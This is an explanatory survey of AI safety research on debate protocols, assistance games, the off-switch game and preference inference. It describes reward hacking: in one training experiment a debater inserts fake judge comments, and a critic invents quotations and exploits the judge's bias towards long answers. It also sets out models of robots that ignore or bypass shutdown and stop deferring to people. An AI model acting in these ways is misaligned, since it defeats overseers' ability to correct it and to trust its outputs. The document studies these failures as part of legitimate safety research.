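Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and how much more depends on the number of smaller claims. In the proof, he gives a probability for every combination of answers. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹, so the guarantee is practical only for splits into a few parts. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice plays, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

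The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.

### FBS debate

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed another protocol, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026. They call it FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, an existing mathematical measure that turns out to be the same thing as ρ. Bob no longer estimates anything:

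1. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and answers each of them. Her answers must add up to the conclusion under a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand.
2. Bob calculates ρ for this step. If it is above the agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with odds that come from the same calculation.
4. They repeat this for d levels, and a person then judges the last claim.

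To find the odds, Bob gives each of Alice's answers a weight. Any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion must weigh at least 1, and the weights of all the answers should add up to as little as possible. That smallest total is ρ. Bob then picks an answer at random, in proportion to its weight. If Alice is lying about the conclusion, her false answers weigh at least 1 out of ρ, so he hits one with a chance of at least 1/ρ.

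The earlier example of 99 papers shows how much this depends on the argument. If Alice says 66 of them support a claim, she can be lying only if at least 17 of those answers are false, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. That makes ρ about 4, and one random check exposes a lie about a quarter of the time. If she says 50 do, one false answer is enough, so each has a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

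| Alice's argument | ρ | Chance that one random check exposes a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten records would be enough, and all ten are genuine | 1 | Certain |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | About 4 | At least 1 in 4 |
| All ten steps of a proof are correct | 10 | At least 1 in 10 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | At least 1 in 50 |

These numbers multiply over several levels. Suppose each of the 99 claims rests on 99 others, and each of those on 99 more. A tree with d levels and q claims at each split has q^d claims at the bottom, here 99³ = 970,299. If ρ is 4 at every level, one debate has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of exposing a lie, or 1 in 64. About 300 debates would expose it 99% of the time. If Alice relies on bare majorities at every level, the chance per debate falls to 1 in 125,000.

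Doubly-efficient debate could also settle this question, and a person would have to judge only one claim. But Alice would have to write out all 970,299 claims, and Bob would have to check them.

Bob has to understand how the claims support the conclusion, but he doesn't have to judge whether any particular claim is true, so it doesn't matter that a liar has hidden the error from him. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. These are improvements on prover-estimator debate, although FBS debate handles exactly the same class of problems.

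### Why a cleverer protocol won't help much

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions and use their answers but can't look at how they reach them.

The case of 50 papers out of 99 shows why. Suppose Bob and the judge together check ten papers. At least one of the 50 papers Alice relies on then has no more than a one-in-five chance of being checked. If that paper doesn't support the claim and everything else stays the same, the right verdict is reversed, but at least four times out of five, Bob and the judge see exactly what they saw before. To be right 90% of the time in both situations, they would have to check at least 40 papers.

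With m checks, Bob and the judge have an advantage of at most m/ρ^d in telling a true conclusion from a false one. FBS debate needs roughly ρ^d checks, so it is close to this limit. The limit applies even if Bob is honest and can see the entire tree of claims. The m checks include human judgements that Bob predicts on his own, so the limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, even though it asks a person only one question.

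*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) runs into a similar limit without using a second debater. It presents proofs in which a single untrusted model convinces a much weaker checker that it has carried out a computation correctly. One version works if changing a small share of the human judgements would not change the result. The paper cites an earlier proof that no such method can work for every computation, because when the result depends on every judgement, the checker has to check them all. The difficulty is therefore probably not specific to debate.

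For computations whose code is available, theorists have found much more powerful methods that use the code itself. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but they leave open whether Bob could make better use of his own ability to solve the problems Alice is solving.

### Arguments that fail the condition

Barnes and Christiano found the obstacle in a few physics arguments whose flaws they couldn't locate, and researchers can now state it as an exact condition. The condition allows fragile arguments, but they take more work to check. A proof with 30 steps has a ρ of 30, which is fine because somebody can check 30 steps. Arguments that are both fragile and very large are the problem. In the logic example from the previous section, both claims in every split had to be true, so ρ was 2, and Bob would need as many checks as there are claims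 at the bottom.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used contracts to motivate the 2023 protocol, and Chen and colleagues borrowed the example. But contracts are an awkward case, because a contract is sound only if every passage is sound. Companies and governments have lost millions through misplaced commas. If a contract has 1,000 clauses and a mistake in any one would be serious, ρ is 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest making judgements more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This would make each answer more reliable, but the mistake could still be in just one of the 1,000 clauses.

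Long mathematical proofs fail for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to Lean, a program that checks proofs, and keeping debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. They describe a neat division between these two kinds of claim as an optimistic hope. A security review, for example, is hard to place, because whether code is safe may be a matter of judgement, but a single hole is enough to let an attacker in.

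Prover-estimator debate and FBS debate also require Alice to be able to answer every smaller claim. Stability does not help with a physicist's hunch or a model's rule of thumb, which may have no argument to split into smaller claims.

### Does this answer the obfuscated arguments problem?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol mitigates the problem, because a liar no longer gains anything by obfuscating. They think it is reasonable to require stability, since people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should push her to look for it because fragile arguments lose.

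A sceptic can reply that the judge still can't tell a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one, and that the new protocols only reject both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that rejecting both will sometimes leave a question unanswered even though both debaters know the answer.

Which side is right depends largely on how many important questions have a sturdy argument that a model could find. Nobody knows, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. If there are many, the protocols have mostly removed the obstacle. If there are few, debate will be safe but will reject much of what a capable model could contribute, and developers will be tempted to use something less strict. People who gave up on recursive debate because they thought liars would always win should probably reconsider. The protocols offer less to people who mainly worried that honest experts can't put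 some of what they know into words.

### What happens in training

All of these guarantees assume that the debaters play well, and training may not produce debaters who do.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. They used two copies of a small language model, with larger models in place of the human judge. They updated Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth. Honest debate did not emerge. The models either learned to exploit weaknesses in Bob's estimates or settled into exchanges with no useful information.

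Guan and Hou conclude that the usual training methods may be unable to find a strategy even when it is the best one in theory. They argue that the model's size was not the only cause, but the experiment can't really show this, because the model had only about a billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training. They also trained Bob to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas in the theory his reward is the opposite of Alice's.

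*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a more encouraging result. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won. The researchers kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure how often Alice and the judge were right.

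When the researchers left Bob out, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's accuracy fell while her rewards kept rising.

With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Bob raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy also stayed near it instead of declining. That matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

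Bob was not especially honest, though. He was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did, because he earned points only when Alice lost them. Before the researchers limited the length of his criticisms, he wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this exploitation here, but it also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

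When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply repaired much of the damage. In a separate test, they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured. He learned to do this only slowly, although he could tell right answers from wrong ones.

In July 2026, another team reported a similar experiment with easier problems and smaller models. Alice's solutions improved, but the judge got worse as Bob learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotional language. When Bob had two turns, he would agree with the solution in the first and denounce it in the second. The DeepMind researchers point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, so it had less to learn from honest criticism.

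Neither of these mathematics experiments tests the new protocols directly. Alice writes out a complete solution and Bob criticises it, a setup closest to doubly-efficient debate. Neither debater splits a claim into a tree of subclaims too large to write down, so an obfuscated argument can't be hidden in one.

### The judge at the bottom

The theory also assumes that people judge the final claim correctly, or at least that their errors are random. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, one true and one false. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a short debate between two copies of a strong AI model, but hearing from a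 single AI adviser did not help.

That is a real improvement, but random guessing would score 50%. These participants had to decide the whole question, which is harder than judging one small claim at the end of a recursive debate. Even so, a protocol that depends on its final human judgement needs people to be much more accurate than this. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

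Replacing people with AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while another appeared to get worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that when nobody trains the debaters, debate helps an AI judge only under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of repeating it.

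In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for a system trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs requires theoretical evidence that the protocol rewards honesty and experimental evidence that training works as the theory predicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer prover-estimator debate as a contribution to the theoretical part. They write that the full sketch has "a lot more holes to fill", and they name two problems their protocol doesn't solve, which are systematic errors in human judgement and debaters who hide information in how they choose their smaller claims.

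## How does a wrong model of the human break an assistance game?

Amplification and debate both end with a person judging an answer. In an assistance game, the robot learns what people want by observing their behavior, so nobody has to score its work.

### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes somebody's behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. It identifies two flaws in using that method directly. First, a robot that adopted the goals it inferred from watching someone make coffee would want coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is than to make the coffee as efficiently as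 possible.

They proposed a game for two players instead, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL:

- A human and a robot act in the same world. Both see its current state s and each other's actions, a and b.
- At the start, chance picks θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human sees it.
- Both players know the prior, which is how likely each value of θ was before the game began.
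- After every step, both players receive the same reward, r(s, a, b; θ).

Since the robot receives the human's reward, it has a reason to learn θ, and the human has a reason to teach the robot. Nobody has to program learning or teaching as a separate goal.

In one example assistance game, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that takes this choice at face value learns only that θ is below 0.5. It might guess 0.25 and make 90 staples, actually worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

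Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can always do as well as possible with a robot that considers only the current state and its belief about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve, but it also means that a wrong belief about θ can make everything the robot does afterwards worse. To form that belief, the robot needs a model of how the human chooses. If the human chooses to make two staples, what the robot should infer about θ depends on whether the human is just working or teaching.

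### Why an uncertain robot lets people switch it off

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once somebody has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same researchers asked when a robot in an assistance game would leave the switch alone. The robot has a plan and three choices:

1. It can carry out the plan at once, without giving the human a say.
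2. It can announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot believes the plan is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is therefore worth

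0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

The robot waits if e, the human's error rate, is below 0.4. If the human never errs, waiting is worth three times as much as acting, because the human stops every bad plan and allows every good one.

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | The robot waits if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 − e | e is below 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 − e | e is below 0.2 |
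| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 − e | e is below 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − e | The human never errs, and even then it gains nothing by waiting |

In each row, the robot defers if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. They also proved that a robot certain about the plan's value should defer only to a perfectly rational human.

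Sometimes the robot should not defer to the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

The problem arises when the robot is overconfident in its plans. Suppose a good plan is worth 1, a bad one -1, and a blocked one 0. The robot thinks each plan has a 95% chance of being good, but only 60% are, and the human misjudges 10% of plans. The robot values acting at 0.9 and waiting for the human at 0.85, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.5, because the human would have caught most of the bad plans.

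The robot can also misjudge the human even when it judges its plans correctly. If it correctly gives a plan a 0.6 chance of being good but believes the human errs 45% of the time, it won't wait for the human's decision, even if the human really errs only 5% of the time.

Real people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To capture this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human allows a plan worth U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, the human wrongly blocks a plan worth 1 about 27% of the time, but a plan worth 5 less than 1% of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

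Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive only if the human's decisions carry information. If the switch were pressed at random, the first term would be zero and waiting would never help.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot extremely unsure of itself. In simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and too much doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more options to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. They left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

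### Four ways to lose control of the switch

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines what happens if the programmers make a mistake. It describes a small game with a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50.

In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot calculates the value of the risky option as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The human can advise it, but the robot uses the advice only to learn about θ, and it rates the risky option above the safe one whatever θ is. If the human recommends the safe option, the robot treats this as one of the occasional slips that its model of the human allows for, without considering that its formula might be wrong.

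A robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of games. The loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5, and no game ever pays more than 2, so the average is negative however good the human's advice is. An off switch ought to help, but Carey gives four versions in which it doesn't:

1. The robot decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown order. The earlier theorems assume that it draws the right conclusions about the reward from the evidence it has, and the wrong sign breaks that assumption. A faulty robot ignores the order, because it values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more.
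2. Engineers hard-code the robot to obey, on the assumption that it will stay within reach of the switch. If there is another way to get the risky payoff, a faulty robot takes it to avoid any chance that the human will press the switch.
3. Engineers also give the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down, on the assumption that this will change only what a faulty robot does. But no robot can earn as much by working, so the sound ones shut down too. The human loses nothing and gains nothing.
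4. Engineers instead reward shutting down with exactly what the robot would expect to earn by carrying on once it reaches the switch. They assume that it can't gain anything by avoiding the switch. If it can gain even 0.01, perhaps by using the switch's parts for something else, a faulty robot goes around it, and the human again loses 50 when θ is 1.

Two of these designs work under slightly different conditions. Hard-coding is enough if the robot can't bypass the switch. The human recommends the safe option and orders a shutdown if the robot chooses the risky one, so sound robots earn 1, faulty ones earn 0, and the average is 0.9. The matched reward in the last version also works if avoiding the switch lowers the robot's reward by 0.01 instead of raising it by 0.01. Carey considers that design unsatisfactory because so much depends on such a small difference.

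Another possible safeguard is to make the robot follow orders for a trial period and check how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps following orders. Carey's counterexample is a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It correctly predicts that the human will choose that action every time, so it passes the check. After that, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot ignores every later shutdown order.

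*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a robot in an assistance game shuts down when it should:

- It can work out the hidden facts that the human knows, such as what the human values.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- The human doesn't ask for a shutdown when none is needed.
- It knows everything the human has observed.

These conditions are sufficient, so a robot might behave well without meeting them all. But a robot with a wrong model of the human may not meet the condition about hidden facts, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

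Carey's results matter even though his examples are artificial and almost any safety method can fail if somebody implements it incorrectly. People need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, so a guarantee that requires everything else to be right isn't much use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Carey worked, made a similar point in *New paper*, its announcement of his results, saying that even a system that learns its goals needs additional lines of defence.

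Carey proposed a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for people to verify. The robot should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. He still thought it seemed feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework, though his own scenarios show how hard it is to get those incentives right.

### Telling what people want from what they get wrong

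A wrong model of how people make decisions is much harder to fix than a sign error in code, because nobody has the correct model to compare it with.

Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of how a wrong model of the human can mislead a program that infers goals from behaviour. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a program that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that the person wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the program may infer that the person likes resetting it.

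They also ran a calculation about a woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She cares about it but puts it off until the last day. One version of the program assumed that she was rational apart from some random mistakes. A rational person would either do the task at once or never do it, so after six days this program was very confident that Alice didn't care. When she did the task on the last day, its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started, because the program now explained all nine days as random mistakes.

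The other version allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do. Given the same behaviour, it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

A program can also predict people well with a badly wrong model of them. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that assumes this person enjoys boring work is right on 99% of the days. A program that models the goal could be right every day, but even a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%. If developers choose the program that predicts better, they may choose the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

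Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a program which understood the goal would also predict the details of the work better, and they think this is reasonable but not certain. For many years, language models that ignored grammar predicted the next word better than models built on it, even though linguists knew that sentences have grammatical structure.

Christiano asked whether unlimited data and computing power would remove the difficulty. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, a program with unlimited computing time has a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He considered even this problem wide open.

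To do better than people, a robot has to know which of their actions to copy and which to treat as mistakes. More accurate predictions don't solve this problem, because even a perfect prediction of what people do only lets the robot imitate them. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He thinks simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

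*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turned this difficulty into a mathematical result. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer who sees the behaviour p(R) has to recover both R and p.

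Suppose somebody makes coffee every morning. All of these descriptions fit:

| What the person wants | How the person acts on it |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Fairly well, with ordinary human biases |
| To avoid coffee | By always doing the opposite of what would help |
| To do exactly what they are doing | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine, whatever they want |

Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that would produce the person's behaviour, so behaviour alone rules none of them out. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

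Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data doesn't help here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Changing "wants coffee and acts to get it" into "hates coffee and acts against that preference" adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the two descriptions are about equally simple.

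The last two descriptions in the table are among the simplest, because they contain little more than a record of the behaviour. A realistic description also has to include how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their claims about the opposite and trivial descriptions for any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that a realistic description is more complex than those, and they support this with informal arguments.

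A robot in an assistance game acts on the reward function, so it matters which description of the human it chooses, even when two descriptions make all the same predictions. If it chooses the wrong one, it might keep people away from coffee. One could object that this argument proves too much, because physicists could also divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, yet they find a sensible division. But someone who only wants predictions can use any division that gives the same predictions.

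Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. Developers could try to find a small set of these "normative assumptions", build them into the robot and let it learn the rest from data. Finding a good enough set is the missing step in assistance games.

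### When the robot has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because the human knows something it doesn't. MIRI researchers argued that this reason to wait disappears once the robot has learned everything it expects to learn, a problem they called fully updated deference.

The robot that gives its plan a 0.6 chance of being good values waiting at 0.6 − e. Suppose it could also disable the switch, watch the human for a month to find out whether the plan is good, and carry it out only if it is. This option is worth 0.6 minus the loss from the delay. If that loss is less than e, the robot disables the switch now, while it is still uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, but they warned that other sources could give the robot a reason to disable the switch, learn and then decide.

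A robot that stops deferring once it has learned what people want does little harm if what it learned is true, because it then overrules people only when they are wrong. If it learned something false, it behaves like a robot with a fixed wrong goal. Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates this with an AI system that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. The system is unsure only about the colour, which gives it some reason to listen to people. Once it learns that the colour is red, it has no reason to let anyone stop it.

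Alexander also published an exchange on this argument between Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who proposed assistance games, and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell replied that the argument misunderstands the proposal. He said the robot should start from a weak prior, which spreads its belief over many possible goals, and narrow it gradually. In the meantime, it acts cautiously and asks permission. It could become certain of something as bad as the paperclip goal only if its designers had given every other kind of goal a probability of zero.

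He added that a robot that keeps observing is no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Without that guarantee, the robot can't be sure that people will allow it to observe, so it has a reason to ask. And if the robot ends up with a goal that is only 0.1% worse for people than the right one, they still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

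Yudkowsky answered that the robot can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, once it concludes that further evidence isn't worth collecting. It then acts on an average of the goals it still considers possible, and he expects that average to be far from what people value under any learning rule anyone can currently state. Even a perfect rule would only remove the need for correction. The system still wouldn't allow it, so if the designers had left out a line of code, they couldn't add it back.

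Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct. Russell's reply answers the paperclip example, which requires the designers to have excluded every sensible goal from the start. But a weak prior over goals isn't enough in general. The program that watched Alice hadn't ruled out that she cared about her task, but it became confident that she didn't because its model of how she makes decisions was wrong.

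Some mistakes would persist no matter how much evidence the robot saw. Suppose it thinks a person either wants coffee and acts sensibly to get it, or hates coffee and consistently acts against that preference. It starts out believing the first explanation is ten times as likely. Both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so the odds are still ten to one after a million observations. If the designers had started the robot with the opposite odds, it would remain just as convinced of the wrong explanation.

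Russell's point about a 0.1% loss is correct as arithmetic, but it assumes that the robot's goal is already nearly right. A small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the goal. In the example of the boring work, a difference of about one percentage point in accuracy separates the person's real goal from a completely false one.

Yudkowsky's prediction is also unproven. People constantly show, in both words and actions, that they don't want to die, and a robot would have to misread nearly all of this evidence to arrive at a goal that kills everyone. Interpreting words also requires a model of people, but a rough one might be enough to rule out the worst goals. This exchange couldn't settle how large the errors would be in practice, because that is an empirical question.

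The two also disagreed about whether anyone knows how to build such a robot. Alexander had written that training a modern neural network involves no natural place to tell it to be uncertain about somebody's wishes. Russell replied that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with methods that are easier to program. The game-playing program AlphaZero already combines deep learning with an old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky accepted that developers can train such systems to pursue a simple goal in a game whose rules they know. But he said that nobody knows how to make one pursue real paperclips rather than a webcam's picture of them. This is close to the diamond problem in ELK.

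A model of people would help developers a great deal if it were good enough for the AI systems they are running at the time and improved as quickly as those systems do. It may not need to be right in the limit.

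## Can better models of people repair assistance games?

A rough model of people is good enough if small errors in it cause only small errors in the goal a robot infers. Developers could then keep improving the model, and assistance games would be hard but possible to carry out. But if a tiny error can produce a completely wrong goal, more effort may never make the model safe to rely on.

### Which errors the usual models tolerate

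Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors matter for the three models of choice that programs most often use:

- **Optimality:** people always choose a best action.
- **Boltzmann rationality:** people choose action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). Q is what the action is worth in the long run, and β sets how error-prone people are, as in the off-switch game.
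- **Maximal causal entropy:** people maximise their reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

A learned goal is good enough in a weaker sense if it has the same best actions as the real goal, and in a stronger sense if it ranks every possible way of behaving in the right order.

| Assumed model | The learned goal has the right best actions if | The learned goal ranks everything correctly if |
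|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The person fits the model exactly | There is no guarantee |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes the best action most often | The person fits the model, apart from β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition is known | The person fits the model, apart from the size of the bonus |

The Boltzmann model tolerates the widest range of behavior. Skalse and Abate proved that it leads to the best actions exactly when the person has some chance of taking any action but, in every situation, is most likely to take the best one. This condition covers many careless people but not Alice, the procrastinator, because on most days her most likely choice was a bad one.

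All three models can also go wrong if the program misjudges how much the person cares about the future. A discount factor γ measures this. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as the same reward now. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly right discount factor would lead to a nearly right goal, but left the question open.

They answered it a year later, and the answer was no. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance d between goals. It is 0 if two goals rank all ways of behaving in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any two unrelated goals. Write f_γ(R) for the behaviour that a model predicts from someone with goal R and discount factor γ. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then for every ε below 0.5 there are goals R and R̂ such that

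f_γ₁(R̂) = f_γ₂(R) and d(R̂, R) > ε

Here the person has goal R and discount factor γ₂, but the program assumes γ₁. It can explain everything the person does with the goal R̂, which may be about as far from R as a goal picked at random. The result applies to all three models, in any environment where actions make a difference, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how this happens. Someone can walk straight home, which is worth 1 to them, or go by way of a café, which is worth nothing. Their discount factor is 0.90, but the program assumes 0.95. The program might infer that arriving at the café is worth 95 to them and leaving it is worth −100. Leaving comes one step later, so at the assumed factor it counts as −95 and cancels the gain from arriving. These values are wrong, but they predict the person's behaviour perfectly. At the person's real factor, though,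 leaving counts as only −90, so the detour seems to be worth 5. A robot that learned these values and then planned with the correct factor would take them to the café.

Making the assumed discount factor more accurate doesn't rule this out. Even if it is wrong by only 0.001, the same thing happens with a gain of 9,010 and a cost of 10,000. Nobody knows people's discount factors nearly that precisely, and published estimates vary widely. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for programs that are slightly wrong about the results of the person's actions.

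Tiny differences in behaviour can also be enough. Someone with a very faint preference for tea over coffee acts almost exactly like someone with the opposite preference. Ruling out goals whose rewards are all small doesn't help, because large rewards can cancel out, as at the café, and leave only a faint preference.

These are worst-case results, like the counterexamples in ARC's game. One bad pair of goals is enough to make a model fail, even if it works for most people. A program that favored simple goals would probably always reject the story about the café. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule out this remedy, because their program also had to learn how people make mistakes, while here the model of mistakes is fixed. But developers would have to be sure that a person's real goal was among the simple ones.

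*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more hopeful result, which assumes that the person acts just as the model predicts for a goal close to the real one. The learned goal then works about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This covers somebody who is slightly mistaken about the task or more erratic than the program assumes, but it covers Alice only if her delays happen to look like the sensible pursuit of a nearby goal.

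Researchers can also make the models more realistic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, deals with people who are still learning how to get what they want, whereas earlier work assumed people's way of behaving stays fixed.

### A better model of people in Minecraft

Developers may not need guarantees if their model of people works in practice. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a far larger assistance game than anyone had solved before. An assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, but only the person sees the blueprint. The building site is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct block change and lose a point for each wrong one.

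A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses about the house were usually wrong and lowered its score. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts what the house will look like and what the person will do next, and a search adapted from AlphaZero uses those predictions to choose the assistant's next action.

The assistant trains with a simulated person, so somebody has to build one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping. They then compared eight models of a builder. Three of them show what went wrong and what worked:

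| Builder, working alone | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rational planner | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded people | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

The rational planner was much too fast and predicted people's individual actions badly. Pure imitation predicted them well, but its small errors added up until it fell behind. The combined model did well on both speed and prediction, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their main assistant.

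In simulated games, the combined model needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about 26% of the house. Another assistant, trained to imitate the experienced player, built about 3%.

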